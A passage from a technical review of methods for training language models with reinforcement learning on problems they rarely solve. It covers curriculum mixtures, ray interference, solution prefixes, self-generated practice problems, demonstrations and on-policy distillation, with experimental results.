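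A model trained only on the graphs with five branches of five nodes solved about 65% of the hard graphs. So most of the improvement came from transfer, and practice on the hard graphs added about 20 percentage points.

### Easy problems that held back hard ones

Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026), in *POPE*, got the opposite result in mathematics. They collected 256 competition problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct had failed in all 128 attempts at each, with a generous limit of 32,000 tokens per attempt. They trained the model with GRPO either on these problems alone or on a mix of these and easier problems that it solved about 30% of the time.

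Training on the hard problems alone raised pass@1 on them from 0.6% to 13.6%. With 256 easy problems added, pass@1 reached only 8.2%, and with about 1,000 added, only 2.2%. The easy problems sped up progress at first, but pass@32 on the hard problems levelled off below what training on the hard problems alone achieved. Problems that the model initially solved about 60% of the time were even less helpful.

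Part of the loss may be due to dilution. Only about a fifth of the problems in the largest mixture were hard, so the model would practise them much less in the same number of training steps. Going from 256 to 1,000 easy problems hardly changed pass@16 on the hard set (23.8% and 25.1%), while pass@1 fell by almost three quarters. This fits the dilution explanation if the model found about as many solutions but had less practice at repeating them. Dilution doesn't explain as well why progress levelled off early.

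To look for a further cause, Qu and colleagues trained the model on one hard problem, either alone or with one easy problem. On the hard problem alone, the model got no reward until it happened to succeed, and then it learned quickly. Adding an unrelated easy problem, chosen because its text was the least similar to the hard one's, slowed learning a great deal. The paper gives conflicting results for adding a closely related easy problem. According to the main text, this slightly sped up learning, but according to a figure caption, the model needed many more steps than on the hard problem alone.

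Qu and colleagues also tested several methods for making the model explore. An entropy bonus made the model's outputs steadily more random, but the model solved about as many hard problems as with plain GRPO. Looser clipping had much the same effect. They think this is because one update can greatly raise the probability of a few words in a rare success, such as "wait", without making the rest of that solution likely.

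Training for pass@k worsened results as k increased. In the version used, failed attempts share the credit when another attempt in the group succeeds. With one success among eight rollouts, each failure gets (k − 1)/7 of the reward for the success, which is 43% for k = 4. For k = 8, all eight rollouts get the same reward, so the model learns nothing from the group.

### How learning one task can suppress another

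Qu and colleagues attribute the harm from easy problems to *ray interference*, which Schaul, Borsa and colleagues (2019) described for reinforcement learning generally in *Ray Interference*. It occurs only when tasks compete for the same weights, so that improving one makes another worse, and the policy learns slowly on tasks it does badly at, as happens when it learns from its own samples.

Their simplest example has two tasks with two possible actions each. Each task has a weight of its own, and they share one weight that favours the right action for one task and the wrong action for the other. If e is the success rate on the easier task and h the success rate on the harder one, exact policy gradient training changes h at the rate

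dh/dt = 2h²(1 − h)² − e(1 − e) × h(1 − h)

The first term is the speed of learning from rewards, doubled because two weights affect each task. The second is the interference. When h is small, the first term shrinks in proportion to h² and the second only in proportion to h, so the interference is larger. If e is 50% and h is 1%, the interference is about 13 times as large as the learning, and the model gets worse at the harder task.

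This continues until the policy has nearly mastered the easier task and e(1 − e) is close to zero. By then, h has fallen from 1% to about 0.07%. The policy can now learn the harder task, but the time needed is roughly proportional to 1/h, so learning takes more than ten times as long as it would have from 1%. Schaul and colleagues found that a policy with eight competing tasks typically learned a few together and the rest one at a time, and that each plateau was far longer than the one before.

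The plateaus disappeared when the researchers removed either condition. Using separate networks for the tasks removed the competition. Supervised training on the right actions, or sampling actions uniformly at random instead of from the policy, removed the link between poor performance and slow learning. A large language model can't easily have a separate network for every problem, but its many weights leave more room to learn tasks without interference. Schaul and colleagues note that many reinforcement learning systems don't have these plateaus.

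### Relying on what the model learned first

*On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* offers another explanation for why training neglects hard problems. *Primacy bias* is a network's tendency to keep relying on what it learned early on. Easy problems are those the base model's features already handle well, so small changes to the weights are enough to improve on them. Hard problems may require the features to change, which takes much longer.

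The researchers first tested this with a small network that recognises handwritten digits. They pretrained it on data in which some digits were common and others rare, then trained it further with GRPO and a reward of 1 for the right digit. The more uneven the pretraining data, the longer the network took to learn the rare digits. GRPO lowered pass@k when the network had been pretrained this way, but not when it started from random weights.

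They then measured how much reinforcement learning changes language models. If training barely alters a model's features, a linear approximation around the base model should predict the trained model's outputs. For four published models trained with reinforcement learning, the KL divergence between the approximation and the trained model ranged from 0.04 to 0.13. For two models trained by supervised fine-tuning, it was 12.7 and 17.9.

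In mathematics, they trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on problems of different difficulty and measured pass@128 on OlympiadBench, a set of difficult competition problems. The score rose from 68.8% to 69.9% after training on hard problems only, but fell to 66.4% after training on easy problems only and to 67.9% after training on the full dataset. These differences are small, but they are in the same direction as the results of Qu and colleagues. The "hard" problems excluded any that the model still couldn't solve after training, so the experiment did not test problems that were entirely out of reach.

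Training on hard problems alone helps distinguish the two explanations. Removing easy problems should remove ray interference, but learning should still be slow if the model's features are the obstacle. The evidence suggests that both contribute. Qu and colleagues' model learned much more on the hard problems when it trained without the easy ones, while the model in the primacy bias study improved little on its hardest problems even when it trained on nothing else.

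### Why mixing helped in one study and hurt in the other

The models started with different success rates on the hard problems. In the graph search, training on the hard task alone produced no progress, so adding easier graphs could hardly make the result worse. Qu and colleagues' problems had an average success rate of 0.6%, which is enough for GRPO to start learning, and the easy problems took up training that could have gone to the hard ones, where GRPO was already working.

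A model can also solve graphs of any size with the same skill, by following a branch, backing up and trying the next. Suppose it handles each node correctly 90% of the time. It would then get through all 25 nodes of a small graph 7% of the time, and all 100 nodes of a large one 0.003% of the time. If practice on small graphs raised its accuracy to 99.5% per node, it would get through the small graph 88% of the time and the large one 61% of the time. So a modest gain in a shared skill can turn a practically impossible task into one the model usually solves. Such a gain would help much less with a mathematics problem that requires an idea the model doesn't have.

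The second term in Schaul and colleagues' equation suppresses learning on the harder task when the two tasks are unrelated, but it becomes positive if the shared weight helps both. When successes are rare and h is small, that term is still much larger than the first, so the harder task improves mainly through practice on the easier one.

Even then, training on the easier task stops helping once the policy has mastered it. In this two-task example, the log-odds of success on the harder task rise about half as much as on the easier one. Taking the easier task from 30% to 99% would multiply the harder task's odds by about 15. A success rate of 1% would rise to 13%, but a rate of one in a million would rise only to 15 in a million. Closing a gap that large would take several intermediate levels of difficulty. Language models can transfer more than this toy model allows, as the graph search shows,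 so the numbers only illustrate why the gap matters.

In *Teaching Models to Teach Themselves*, Sundaram, Quan and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on MATH problems that it had failed in all of 128 attempts. Adding ordinary MATH problems worked clearly better than training on the hard ones alone, and adding 128 randomly chosen problems helped about as much as adding the full training set of 6,750. So the results can't differ simply because mathematics is unlike graph search. Perhaps the Llama model started out weaker at mathematics than Qwen3-4B-Instruct and so had more general skills to gain from ordinary problems. No experiment has compared the two models on matched mixtures of hard and ordinary problems.

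Results also depend on whether the model trains on easy and hard tasks together or in sequence. If the easy tasks come first, they don't compete with the hard ones later, but the model may forget some of what it learned from them. Sundaram and colleagues tried both approaches and chose easy problems first for MATH but a constant mixture for HARP, another competition dataset. *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) had a language model write progressively easier versions of hard programming questions. These gave modest gains when training moved from easy to hard in distinct stages, and less consistent gains when the stages overlapped or the model saw all levels throughout.

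### Starting near the end

A trainer can also keep the original task and shorten the part the policy has to do. *Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (2020), a survey, traces this idea to an old robotics method, "learning from easy missions", in which a robot starts close to its goal at first and then further and further away.

Florensa, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Reverse Curriculum Generation for Reinforcement Learning*, automated the choice of starting points. One of their tasks was to have a simulated robot arm place a ring on a peg. With a reward only for success, the arm almost never succeeds by chance. With a reward for bringing the ring closer to the bottom of the peg, it learns to put the ring down beside the peg, and never learns to lift it over the top. Their method needs only one example of the finished state:

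1. Start with the ring already on the peg.
2. Make short sequences of random movements from there to reach nearby positions.
3. Train the policy to finish the task from those positions.
4. Keep the positions from which it succeeds sometimes but not always, and repeat from step 2 with these, mixing in some earlier ones so that the policy does not forget them.

Florensa and colleagues used this method to solve navigation and manipulation tasks that standard methods could not. The simulator must be able to put the robot in any position, and the movements must be roughly reversible. The method can work for putting a ring on a peg, since random movements can take the ring off again, but not for scrambling an egg, which they can't undo.

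Salimans and Chen (2018), in *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*, started their agent from points in a recorded game. The first point was just before the end of the recording. Whenever at least 20% of the agent's attempts matched the recorded score from that point on, the researchers moved the starting point a little further back, until the agent was playing from the beginning.

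The simplest example is an agent walking along a cliff of N steps. At each step, one of two actions takes it forward and the other makes it fall, and only the last step earns a reward. A random agent starting from the beginning needs about 2ᴺ attempts to succeed once. If it starts one step from the end, it succeeds half the time. The starting point then moves back one step at a time, so each stage adds only one new choice to learn, and the total number of steps grows with N². For N = 20, that is on the order of 400 steps instead of a million.

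In Montezuma's Revenge, the recording scored 71,500 points and the trained agent scored 74,500. The agent found extra diamonds and used a key that reappears after a while, which neither researcher had known about. Training took two weeks on 128 graphics processors. The score fell to about 10,000 when the game sometimes repeated the agent's last action at random, and the method worked much less well on two other Atari games, Gravitar and Pitfall. Salimans and Chen found that moving the starting point on a fixed schedule was not good enough for a game this hard, and that the timing had to depend on the agent's success.

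### Prefixes of written solutions

For a language model, the equivalent of a later starting point is the beginning of a correct solution. Qu and colleagues' own method, POPE, puts such a prefix in the prompt:

1. Take a correct solution to each hard problem, usually written by a person, and cut it at several evenly spaced points.
2. Find the shortest prefix from which the base model succeeds at least once. If none works, use a random prefix of less than a quarter of the solution.
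3. Put the prefix in the prompt and instruct the model to study it and continue from there.
4. Train with GRPO on equal numbers of prompts with and without prefixes.

The prefix is part of the prompt, so the model learns only from text it wrote itself. Fine-tuning on the full solutions instead left pass@1 on the hard problems at 2.0%. The results below are for prompts without prefixes. HMMT is a student competition that Qu and colleagues consider harder than AIME.

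| Training problems | Hard set, pass@1 | Hard set, pass@16 | HMMT 2025, pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.6% | 7.4% | 29.1% |
| Hard | 13.6% | 32.9% | 31.0% |
| Hard, with prefixes | 15.5% | 42.5% | 37.8% |
| Hard and 256 easy | 8.2% | 23.8% | 37.2% |
| Hard and 256 easy, with prefixes | 14.3% | 38.9% | 38.1% |
| Hard and 1,000 easy | 2.2% | 25.1% | 37.0% |
| Hard and 1,000 easy, with prefixes | 14.0% | 36.4% | 40.5% |

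Prefixes helped only a little when the model trained on hard problems alone, at least on single attempts. They helped much more when the mixture also contained easy problems, because they almost cancelled the harm from adding those problems. Most of these results are on the training problems, but the model also improved on HMMT, which it had not trained on.

A model that learns to succeed with a prefix may still fail without one, because it has to reach a similar point on its own. Qu and colleagues think it can learn to do this because reasoning models often go back over earlier steps. When the model continues from a prefix, it restates and rechecks parts of it, and so practises reasoning that it could also produce from the beginning. To test this, they told the model to continue without repeating or mentioning anything in the prefix. As they had predicted, it then solved more problems with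 prefixes but did worse without them.

A fixed prefix was enough in their experiments, whereas the fixed schedule in Montezuma's Revenge was not. They attribute this to the same habit of going back, and note that earlier work with models that give short answers had to adjust the length of the prefix during training. *AutoScaffold* (2026) makes such adjustments by having an AI system review how a 1.5-billion-parameter model is doing on 12,506 mathematics problems. At one review, all the rollouts had failed in 575 of 2,560 groups. Extending prefixes from 25% of the solution to 45% or 50% had earlier led to successes on between 55% and 60% of such problems, so the system extended them again. It slowly shortened the prefixes of problems that the model solved more than half the time. It also tracked the model's success rate on 200 separate problems without hints, to check that the model wasn't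 becoming dependent on them.

Only a few training problems may need to be made easier. In *Unlocking the Unsolvable* (2026), Qwen3-1.7B failed all 64 attempts on only 147 of 2,000 competition problems, about 7%. The model learned nothing from most of these throughout ordinary training, but it began to learn from them with guidance from a teacher. Prefixes also require a correct solution to every hard problem, and nobody has one for an open question.

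### Variants of a single problem

When nobody has a solution, the trainer can still generate related problems. According to Sundaram and colleagues, in Google DeepMind's AlphaProof a language model writes variations on the theorem that the system is trying to prove, and these serve as a "natural curriculum" for additional training on that problem.

Formal proof suits this approach because Lean can check a proof of any variant without an answer key. False or irrelevant variants waste computation, but they don't lead to rewards for invalid proofs. The trainer has to repeat the extra training for each new target problem, so it is worthwhile mainly when a single solution is very valuable.

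*Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) trains both the model that writes problems and the model that solves them. The writer, called the conjecturer, is given a target problem and learns to write new, relevant problems of suitable difficulty. The solver learns from its correct solutions to problems it solves no more than half the time. This limit keeps the many successes on easy variants from dominating training.

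Without an exact checker, the answers to generated problems can be wrong. *TTSR* (2026) has a model examine its failed attempts at test questions and write variants that target the weaknesses it finds. The model has no answer key for the original questions, so it treats its most common answer as correct. This is reasonable if the model is usually right, but at a 1% success rate the most common answer is probably wrong, and the model may count its few correct attempts as failures.

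### Models that write their own practice problems

Sundaram and colleagues asked whether a model can write useful practice problems for a task that it can't do. Their method, SOAR, starts with two copies of the same model, a teacher and a student:

1. The teacher writes several sets of 64 mathematics questions with answers.
2. For each set, a copy of the student trains on it for ten short steps.
3. The trained copy attempts a sample of the hard problems. The teacher's reward is the improvement in accuracy over the student before that training.
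4. The student returns to its earlier state, unless the teacher's recent rewards have averaged more than one percentage point. In that case, the best trained copy becomes the new student.

The teacher never sees the hard problems. It learns about them only through the student's results.

After training on the hard MATH problems alone, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct had a pass@32 of 9.6% on similar held-out problems. Adding the questions that had led to a new student raised this by 9.3 points, while using four times as many rollouts per problem without those questions raised it by only 2.8. On HARP, the questions added 4.2 points. Questions written for MATH also helped with problems from OlympiadBench, which was not used to train the teacher. On MATH, the generated questions gave about three quarters of the benefit of the full set of real ones, so a trainer who already has suitable easier problems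 has little reason to generate more.

Only a third of the generated questions had fully correct answers, although 63% made mathematical sense. Sundaram and colleagues conclude that for a model in this position, the content and structure of a question matter more than the correctness of its answer. An alternative teacher, rewarded for writing questions of moderate difficulty, gave correct answers more often (55%), but its questions were less useful and far less varied. By one measure, a set of them contained about 11 distinct ideas, compared with 32 to 35 for SOAR's teachers. One of the three teachers rewarded for moderate difficulty wrote questions that brought almost no progress on any of the datasets.

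Writing the questions did not make the teacher better at solving the hard problems itself. Some sets of questions from the untrained model worked as well as those from trained teachers, so the model could already write useful questions before training. Training made it do so more reliably.

The main drawback is the amount of computation required. *CompassPlay* (2026) reimplemented SOAR, needed 16 student training runs for every update to the teacher, and stopped after 20 updates. At that rate, the 200 updates that Sundaram and colleagues allowed would take 3,200 runs.

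*Question Begets Question* (2026) generates new problems from real ones within a certain range of difficulty, updates the set as the model improves, and trains on the final answers, a signal that is easier to obtain. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy rose from 5.6% to 16.5% on the AIME problems of 2025 and 2026, but reached only 11.4% when the new problems came from the model's hardest failures instead. Its accuracy also rose from 0% to 5.3% on 499 real problems that it never solved in the initial sampling and that the method never used to generate new ones. Some of that rise could be due to chance in the initial sampling, but it suggests that training on problems at the edge of a model's ability can help it solve harder ones.

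### Choosing a mixture and spotting failure

Before building a mixture, a trainer can test for transfer by training briefly on the easier tasks alone and measuring pass@k on the hard ones before and after. In the graph search, such a run would have shown most of the eventual gain. If pass@k doesn't improve, the easier tasks probably teach the wrong skill or leave too large a gap in difficulty, and the trainer should try different ones before adding more of the same.

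When the right difficulty level is unclear, it makes sense to include several levels from the same family of tasks. *LILO* (Foster, Sims and colleagues, 2025) proposes automatically selecting the questions the model can learn the most from. But Schaul and colleagues warn that choosing tasks by recent progress can make ray interference worse, because the tasks that are already improving get even more practice. Reserving a fixed share of rollouts for the hard tasks guards against this.

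If the model already succeeds occasionally on the hard tasks, the trainer should compare training on the mixture with training on the hard tasks alone. Both runs should get the same number of rollouts on the hard tasks. Otherwise, the mixture could do worse because it included fewer of those rollouts, and the trainer could mistake this for interference from the easier tasks. If correct solutions are available, the comparison could also include a run in which the model starts from prefixes of those solutions.

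The average reward can rise even when a mixture fails to teach the model the hard problems. In the two graph mixtures that failed, it levelled off at about 0.5 because the model had mastered only the easy half. Scores on standard tests can also mislead. In Qu and colleagues' experiments, adding 1,000 easy problems without prefixes raised pass@1 on AIME 2025 from 50% to 62%, while pass@1 on the hard set fell from 13.6% to 2.2%.

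Plotting the success rate separately for each level of difficulty reveals such failures. If the model is improving on the easy tasks and getting worse on the hard ones, the trainer can reduce the share of easy tasks or train in stages. If the success rate on the hard tasks stays at zero after the model has mastered the easy ones, reading some rollouts may reveal a shortcut, such as trying only two branches. When training uses prefixes, the success rate without them is the one to watch. If it stays flat while the rate with prefixes keeps rising, the model is learning to finish solutions that it can't begin, and it needs shorter prefixes or more practice without any.

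## Starting from demonstrations or a better base model

Besides using a curriculum to change the tasks, a trainer can change the model before feedback training begins, by fine-tuning it on worked solutions or pretraining it on more relevant text. If this *warm start* raises the success rate p on the original task from one in a million to one in a hundred, ordinary GRPO can then train the model.

Without such help, training on rewards can eliminate a skill that the model seldom uses successfully. In *GRPO, SFT, and teaching reasoning through arithmetic*, the blogger leon2k2k2k trained a 3-billion-parameter model with GRPO on arithmetic problems. The trained model solved 67% of the addition and subtraction problems in one attempt and 94% within ten, but it solved none of the multiplication problems within ten. On problems that needed multiplication, 22% of the model's attempts contained a multiplication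 or division sign at the start of training, but none did by iteration 200. All four rollouts in a group nearly always failed on these problems, so training did not reinforce multiplying. The model presumably learned to use only addition and subtraction from the problems where that worked.

### What a demonstration adds

A *demonstration* is a good output that comes from somewhere other than the policy. Supervised fine-tuning on a demonstration raises its probability even if the policy has never sampled it, so learning is fast even when p is tiny.

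A text can be practically impossible to sample even if no single token in it is surprising. If a model gives each token in a 200-token solution a probability of 70%, the probability of the whole solution is 0.7²⁰⁰, or about one in 10³¹. If fine-tuning raises the probability of each token to 97%, that becomes about one in 440. The model's success rate is higher than this, because it includes every correct solution.

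Training a model on demonstrations before training it by feedback is useful only if it also raises the success rate on problems without demonstrations, because the trainer already has answers to the demonstrated ones. How much the success rate rises on those other problems depends partly on where the demonstrations come from.

Human solutions can be collected without a stronger model, and experts can verify them. But a polished solution leaves out the false starts and checks that led to it, and may be unlike anything the model would write. In the POPE study, fine-tuning on full solutions, mostly written by people, helped far less than GRPO without solutions.

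A stronger model can write hundreds of thousands of demonstrations, including the reasoning, and a checker can discard the ones that fail. Training on the rest is a form of *distillation*. When DeepSeek compared distillation with large-scale reinforcement learning on Qwen2.5-32B, reinforcement learning brought the model to 47.0% on AIME 2024, while fine-tuning on about 800,000 examples prepared with DeepSeek-R1 brought it to 72.6%. Distillation is the better choice when a stronger model exists, but someone must first train that model by other means.

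Further pretraining on related material, often called *mid-training*, doesn't require solutions to the target problems. Textbooks, code and worked examples on related subjects can supply knowledge the model lacks. The trainer needs far more text than with demonstrations and has less control over what the model learns from it.

### DeepSeek-R1 with and without opening examples

The DeepSeek run that raised the AIME score from 15.6% to 77.9% used no demonstrations after pretraining. The resulting model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, reasoned well, but its answers were hard to read and mixed languages. To make DeepSeek-R1, the company first fine-tuned the same base model on a few thousand examples of long, readable reasoning. It then applied reinforcement learning, fine-tuned again on a much larger set of selected outputs, and finished with more reinforcement learning.

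The opening examples made the model better at following instructions but worse at mathematics. After the first fine-tuning, it scored 59.0% on AIME, well below R1-Zero. DeepSeek attributed the lower score to the small number of examples. Reinforcement learning raised the score to 74.0%, and the finished R1 reached 79.8%. The opening examples mainly made the reasoning readable. R1 did not need them to find successes, since the base model was already solving about one AIME problem in six.

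R1-Zero's success is a poor guide to what a weak base model can do unaided, because it began with DeepSeek-V3-Base, one of the strongest open models of its time. DeepSeek wrote that reflection and exploring alternative approaches "arise spontaneously" during its training (quoted in Wolfe's *GRPO++*), which is true in the sense that nobody demonstrated them in that run. But *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) concludes that base models already have core abilities such as error correction, and that drawing these out on complex tasks takes a lot of compute.

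In June 2026, Hugh Zhang reported that GPT-2, a very weak base model that OpenAI released in 2019, reached 24% on GSM8K after supervised training on solutions followed by reinforcement learning. GPT-J, which has four times as many parameters as the largest GPT-2, reached only 10.7% with STaR, where it learned from solutions it had written itself. The comparison is loose because the two experiments are years apart and differ in more than the demonstrations. Zhang's final score also combines the effects of both training stages, so it doesn't show how much reinforcement learning added.

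### Teaching habits instead of answers

Demonstrations can help even if their answers are wrong, as long as they show a useful way of working. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) trained two small models, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, in the same way on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. They wanted to explain why Qwen reached about 60% and Llama about 30%.

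Before any training, Qwen already tended to check its results, back up when an approach failed, set intermediate goals, and work backwards from the target. Llama did these things much less. The researchers fine-tuned Llama on a small set of examples that showed these habits and then repeated the reinforcement learning. After that, Llama matched or exceeded Qwen.

Llama improved about as much when the examples had the same habits but reached wrong answers. Examples padded to the same length with meaningless filler did not help, so the benefit didn't come simply from writing more. Llama also improved like Qwen after further pretraining on mathematical web text filtered and rewritten to contain more of these habits.

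*Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (Deng, Hsu and colleagues, 2025) cites several studies in which the logical structure of a demonstration mattered more than whether its content was correct. Demonstrations can also come from search algorithms instead of people or language models. *How Much Backtracking is Enough?* (2025) used such algorithms, which let the trainers set how many times each demonstration backtracked. Harder problems needed demonstrations with more backtracking.

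Countdown is an unusually favourable case, though, because it requires little more than simple arithmetic, persistence and a habit of checking, and Llama could already do the arithmetic. Backtracking will not supply a theorem that the model has never seen. A trainer can check whether the failed rollouts contain the steps a solution needs. If they do, and the model fails because it stops early or never checks its work, a few demonstrations of better habits may be enough.

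### Demonstrations that the student can't follow

Good demonstrations can also make a model worse. Deng and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on s1K-1.1, a set of 1,000 hard questions with reasoning and solutions written by DeepSeek-R1. The table shows average accuracy over 32 attempts per problem. AMC and AIME are American competitions, and AMC is the easier of the two.

| Training | AMC 2023 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
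|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.3% | 10.5% | 7.5% |
| Fine-tuning on R1's full reasoning | 26.8% | 3.9% | 5.4% |
| Fine-tuning on R1's final solutions | 36.2% | 5.1% | 3.8% |
| GRPO | 52.0% | 11.1% | 7.4% |
| Fine-tuning on final solutions, then GRPO | 37.6% | 4.9% | 4.5% |
| Supervised Reinforcement Learning | 51.5% | 13.2% | 7.1% |
| Supervised Reinforcement Learning, then GRPO | 52.1% | 13.3% | 8.6% |

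The fine-tuned models wrote more like R1 but solved fewer problems. GRPO recovered almost none of the lost performance, so a bad warm start can be worse than none. Deng and colleagues attribute this to token-by-token imitation of long, difficult texts, which a small model can memorise without learning to reason the way they do.

Size alone can't be the reason, because another 7-billion-parameter Qwen model reached 55.5% on AIME 2024 after DeepSeek fine-tuned it on its 800,000 examples. That model had more mathematics in its pretraining and 800 times as many examples. A thousand demonstrations can be enough to teach a model to use knowledge it already has, but far too few to teach it to reason well above its current level.

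A second problem with learning only from flawless solutions is that they don't show the student how to recover from mistakes. If the student has a 1% chance of straying from the demonstrated kind of text at each step, it will go astray in 63% of its 100-step attempts. Demonstrations that include mistakes and corrections help it learn to recover, which may be part of why examples of backtracking are so effective.

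### Rewarding similarity to an expert's next step

Deng and colleagues' own method, Supervised Reinforcement Learning or SRL, uses the same demonstrations but lets the student find its own reasoning:

1. Cut an expert solution into steps. A solution with N steps gives N − 1 training prompts, each containing the problem and the expert's steps up to some point.
2. Have the model think in its own words and then write the next step.
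3. Reward the step for its similarity to the expert's, and ignore the thinking. An output in the wrong format earns −1.
4. Update the model with GRPO, leaving out groups in which all the rewards are nearly equal.

The similarity is

R = 2M / T

where T is the combined length of the two steps and M is the length of the passages that match. Two identical steps score 1 and two with nothing in common score 0. Because rollouts usually differ in similarity, the model gets an update even if none of them would have led to a correct answer.

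The weakness of this reward is that it compares wording. If the expert writes "x = 12/4 = 3" and the model writes "x = 12/4 = 4", 11 of the 12 characters match, and the wrong step scores 0.92. A valid step that uses a different method might score very low. The reward is therefore a rough guide to the expert's approach, and training with a correctness reward has to follow to get the details right.

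SRL avoided the damage from fine-tuning and beat GRPO by about two points on AIME 2024. On the other two competitions, it beat GRPO only when GRPO training followed it. Deng and colleagues report that SRL gained an average of 3.0 points over the starting model across all their tests, but the seven scores they list for it average only 2.3 points higher. That smaller gain is practically the same as the gain from a reverse curriculum on the same data. Most of SRL's gain disappeared without the filter in step 4.

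The results in programming were stronger. The team made 134,000 single-step prompts from 5,000 successful runs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, and trained a 7-billion-parameter coding model on them. When given the files that needed changing, the trained model repaired 14.8% of the faults in SWE-bench Verified, up from 5.8%. A model fine-tuned from the same starting point on a different set of demonstrations repaired 8.4%, so some of the difference between the two may come from the data.

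SRL needs expert solutions that divide cleanly into steps, and a student that already follows instructions well enough to produce sensible steps. These scores are also averages over test problems, some of which the model could solve from the start, so they are indirect evidence about problems it never solves.

### Letting the student write and the teacher correct

In *on-policy distillation*, the student writes the whole rollout and a stronger model marks every token. A common version gives each token the reward

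log π_teacher(token) − log π_student(token)

where both probabilities depend on the prompt and on everything the student has written so far. If the student writes a minus sign with a probability of 60% where the teacher would do so only 1% of the time, the reward is log(0.01/0.6), or about −4.1. Tokens on which the two agree get about zero. The student thus learns where it went wrong, in situations that it actually gets into, even when all its rollouts fail.

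Alibaba's Qwen team compared reinforcement learning with on-policy distillation on a Qwen3-8B model that had already been through ordinary distillation. Reinforcement learning raised its AIME 2024 score from 55.0% to 67.6%. On-policy distillation raised it to 74.4% from the same starting point, with about a tenth of the GPU hours.

The order of demonstrations and on-policy distillation matters because distillation gives a very weak signal for tokens the student rarely writes. Suppose the right next token has a probability of 90% under the teacher and one in a million under the student. The student almost never writes that token, so the gradient that raises its score is only about 0.00002, compared with about 0.9 for supervised training on the teacher's probabilities at the same position. Ordinary demonstrations are therefore better at introducing something the student never does, while on-policy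 distillation is good at correcting a student that already tries roughly the right things.

The teacher can also be a copy of the student that has the correct answer or a worked solution in its prompt. The student attempts the problem without this help, and the copy's probabilities show which of the student's tokens are unlikely given that help. This *self-distillation* needs no stronger model, and the corrections are close to the student's own style. In STaR's rationalization, the model is also given the answer, but it writes the text itself and the student imitates it.

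A copy of the model that is shown the solution can correct only the mistakes it can then recognise. GPT-J could rarely work out a solution to a GSM8K question even when given the answer. A copy given the answer may also skip straight to it, which the student, not having seen the answer, could do only by guessing. A full worked solution should therefore be a better prompt for the copy than the answer alone.

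### How much pretraining is needed

In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) tested how early in pretraining reinforcement learning begins to work. They pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens, a fifth of them from high-quality mathematics data, and saved copies along the way. They then trained each copy with GRPO, supervised fine-tuning, or fine-tuning followed by GRPO.

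When the model had been pretrained on only 4 billion tokens, GRPO raised its accuracy on GSM8K from about 2% to about 18%. From 10 billion tokens on, GRPO alone did as well as fine-tuning followed by GRPO. That threshold is surprisingly low, since a common rule of thumb recommends about 20 billion tokens for a model of this size.

However, the model could already solve some problems before GRPO. At a success rate of 2%, a group of 32 rollouts, the size used in training, contains at least one success 48% of the time. This is only a rough guide, because the 2% comes from a test with eight worked examples in the prompt, which GRPO did not have. On the copies from before 10 billion tokens, the outcome also depended on luck. Some runs failed, and the 18% comes from those that succeeded. In one failed run, the training reward looked almost the same as in a successful one, but on separate problems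 the model earned little beyond the credit for correct formatting.

On the harder problems of MATH, GRPO alone lagged behind fine-tuning followed by GRPO at every stage of pretraining. Bansal and colleagues tried two remedies:

- A model with 4 billion parameters started out better and ended up better, but it gained no more from GRPO than the smaller one did.
- Another 10 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text made the gain from GRPO much larger, and GRPO alone now matched fine-tuning alone.

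Using more rollouts did not make up for weaker pretraining. In a separate test on GSM8K, groups of 5 and 64 rollouts reached about the same final accuracy, and the smaller groups used much less compute. Copies with a higher pass@k before GRPO generally also had a higher pass@k afterwards, so Bansal and colleagues suggest measuring it beforehand as a way to predict whether GRPO will help that takes little compute.

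Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, controlled the training data more strictly. They built artificial reasoning problems from basic operations, so they knew exactly what the model had seen at each stage. Reinforcement learning extended a skill to a new kind of setting only if pretraining had included at least a little of that setting. It worked best on problems just beyond what the model could reliably solve. Using some of the compute for mid-training gave better results than using the same total for reinforcement learning alone.

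Both experiments used small models, and it is unclear how the thresholds change with size. In both, the relevance of the pretraining data mattered more than its quantity. A trainer whose model fails for lack of knowledge should look for text on the subject before running more rollouts.

### What a warm start can cost

Fine-tuning on one solution per problem tends to narrow the range of solutions a model tries. Bansal and colleagues found that applying GRPO after such fine-tuning raised pass@1 on GSM8K but slightly lowered pass@32, while applying it directly to the pretrained model raised both. Fine-tuning had already raised pass@32 considerably, so it still ended far above the pretrained model's score. This narrowing matters most in long reinforcement learning runs, where the policy needs to keep finding new solutions.

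More varied demonstrations largely solve this problem. The dataset had about 23 solutions for each problem, and a model fine-tuned on all of them had a higher pass@8 and pass@32 than one trained with GRPO. Few tasks come with that many good solutions per problem, but when demonstrations are limited, it is probably better to include several methods for each problem than several wordings of one method.

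Fine-tuning also lowered the model's scores on tests unrelated to mathematics by 4 to 8 points on average, while GRPO barely changed them. *Scalpel vs. Hammer* (2025) likewise found that GRPO amplifies existing abilities and fine-tuning replaces them, though it describes its evidence as preliminary.

To get the benefits of both, Bansal and colleagues calculated a fine-tuning update and a GRPO update at every step and applied the average. This gave the best pass@32 of all the methods that used one solution per problem, and it preserved the unrelated abilities, but its pass@1 was lower than that of either method alone. They cite a warning by Limozin and colleagues that several published ways of mixing imitation and rewards looked good only because they were compared with badly done fine-tuning.

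### When nobody can demonstrate the task

A model trained only to imitate demonstrations will not usually outperform whoever produced them, and for some tasks no one can provide demonstrations. When available, they may still make the policy good enough for rewards to improve it further. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves of strong human players, then improved by playing against itself, and in 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. Its successor AlphaGo Zero used no human games and beat that version 100 games to none. Human demonstrations were a convenient start in Go but turned out to be unnecessary, because self-play always produces a winner to learn from.

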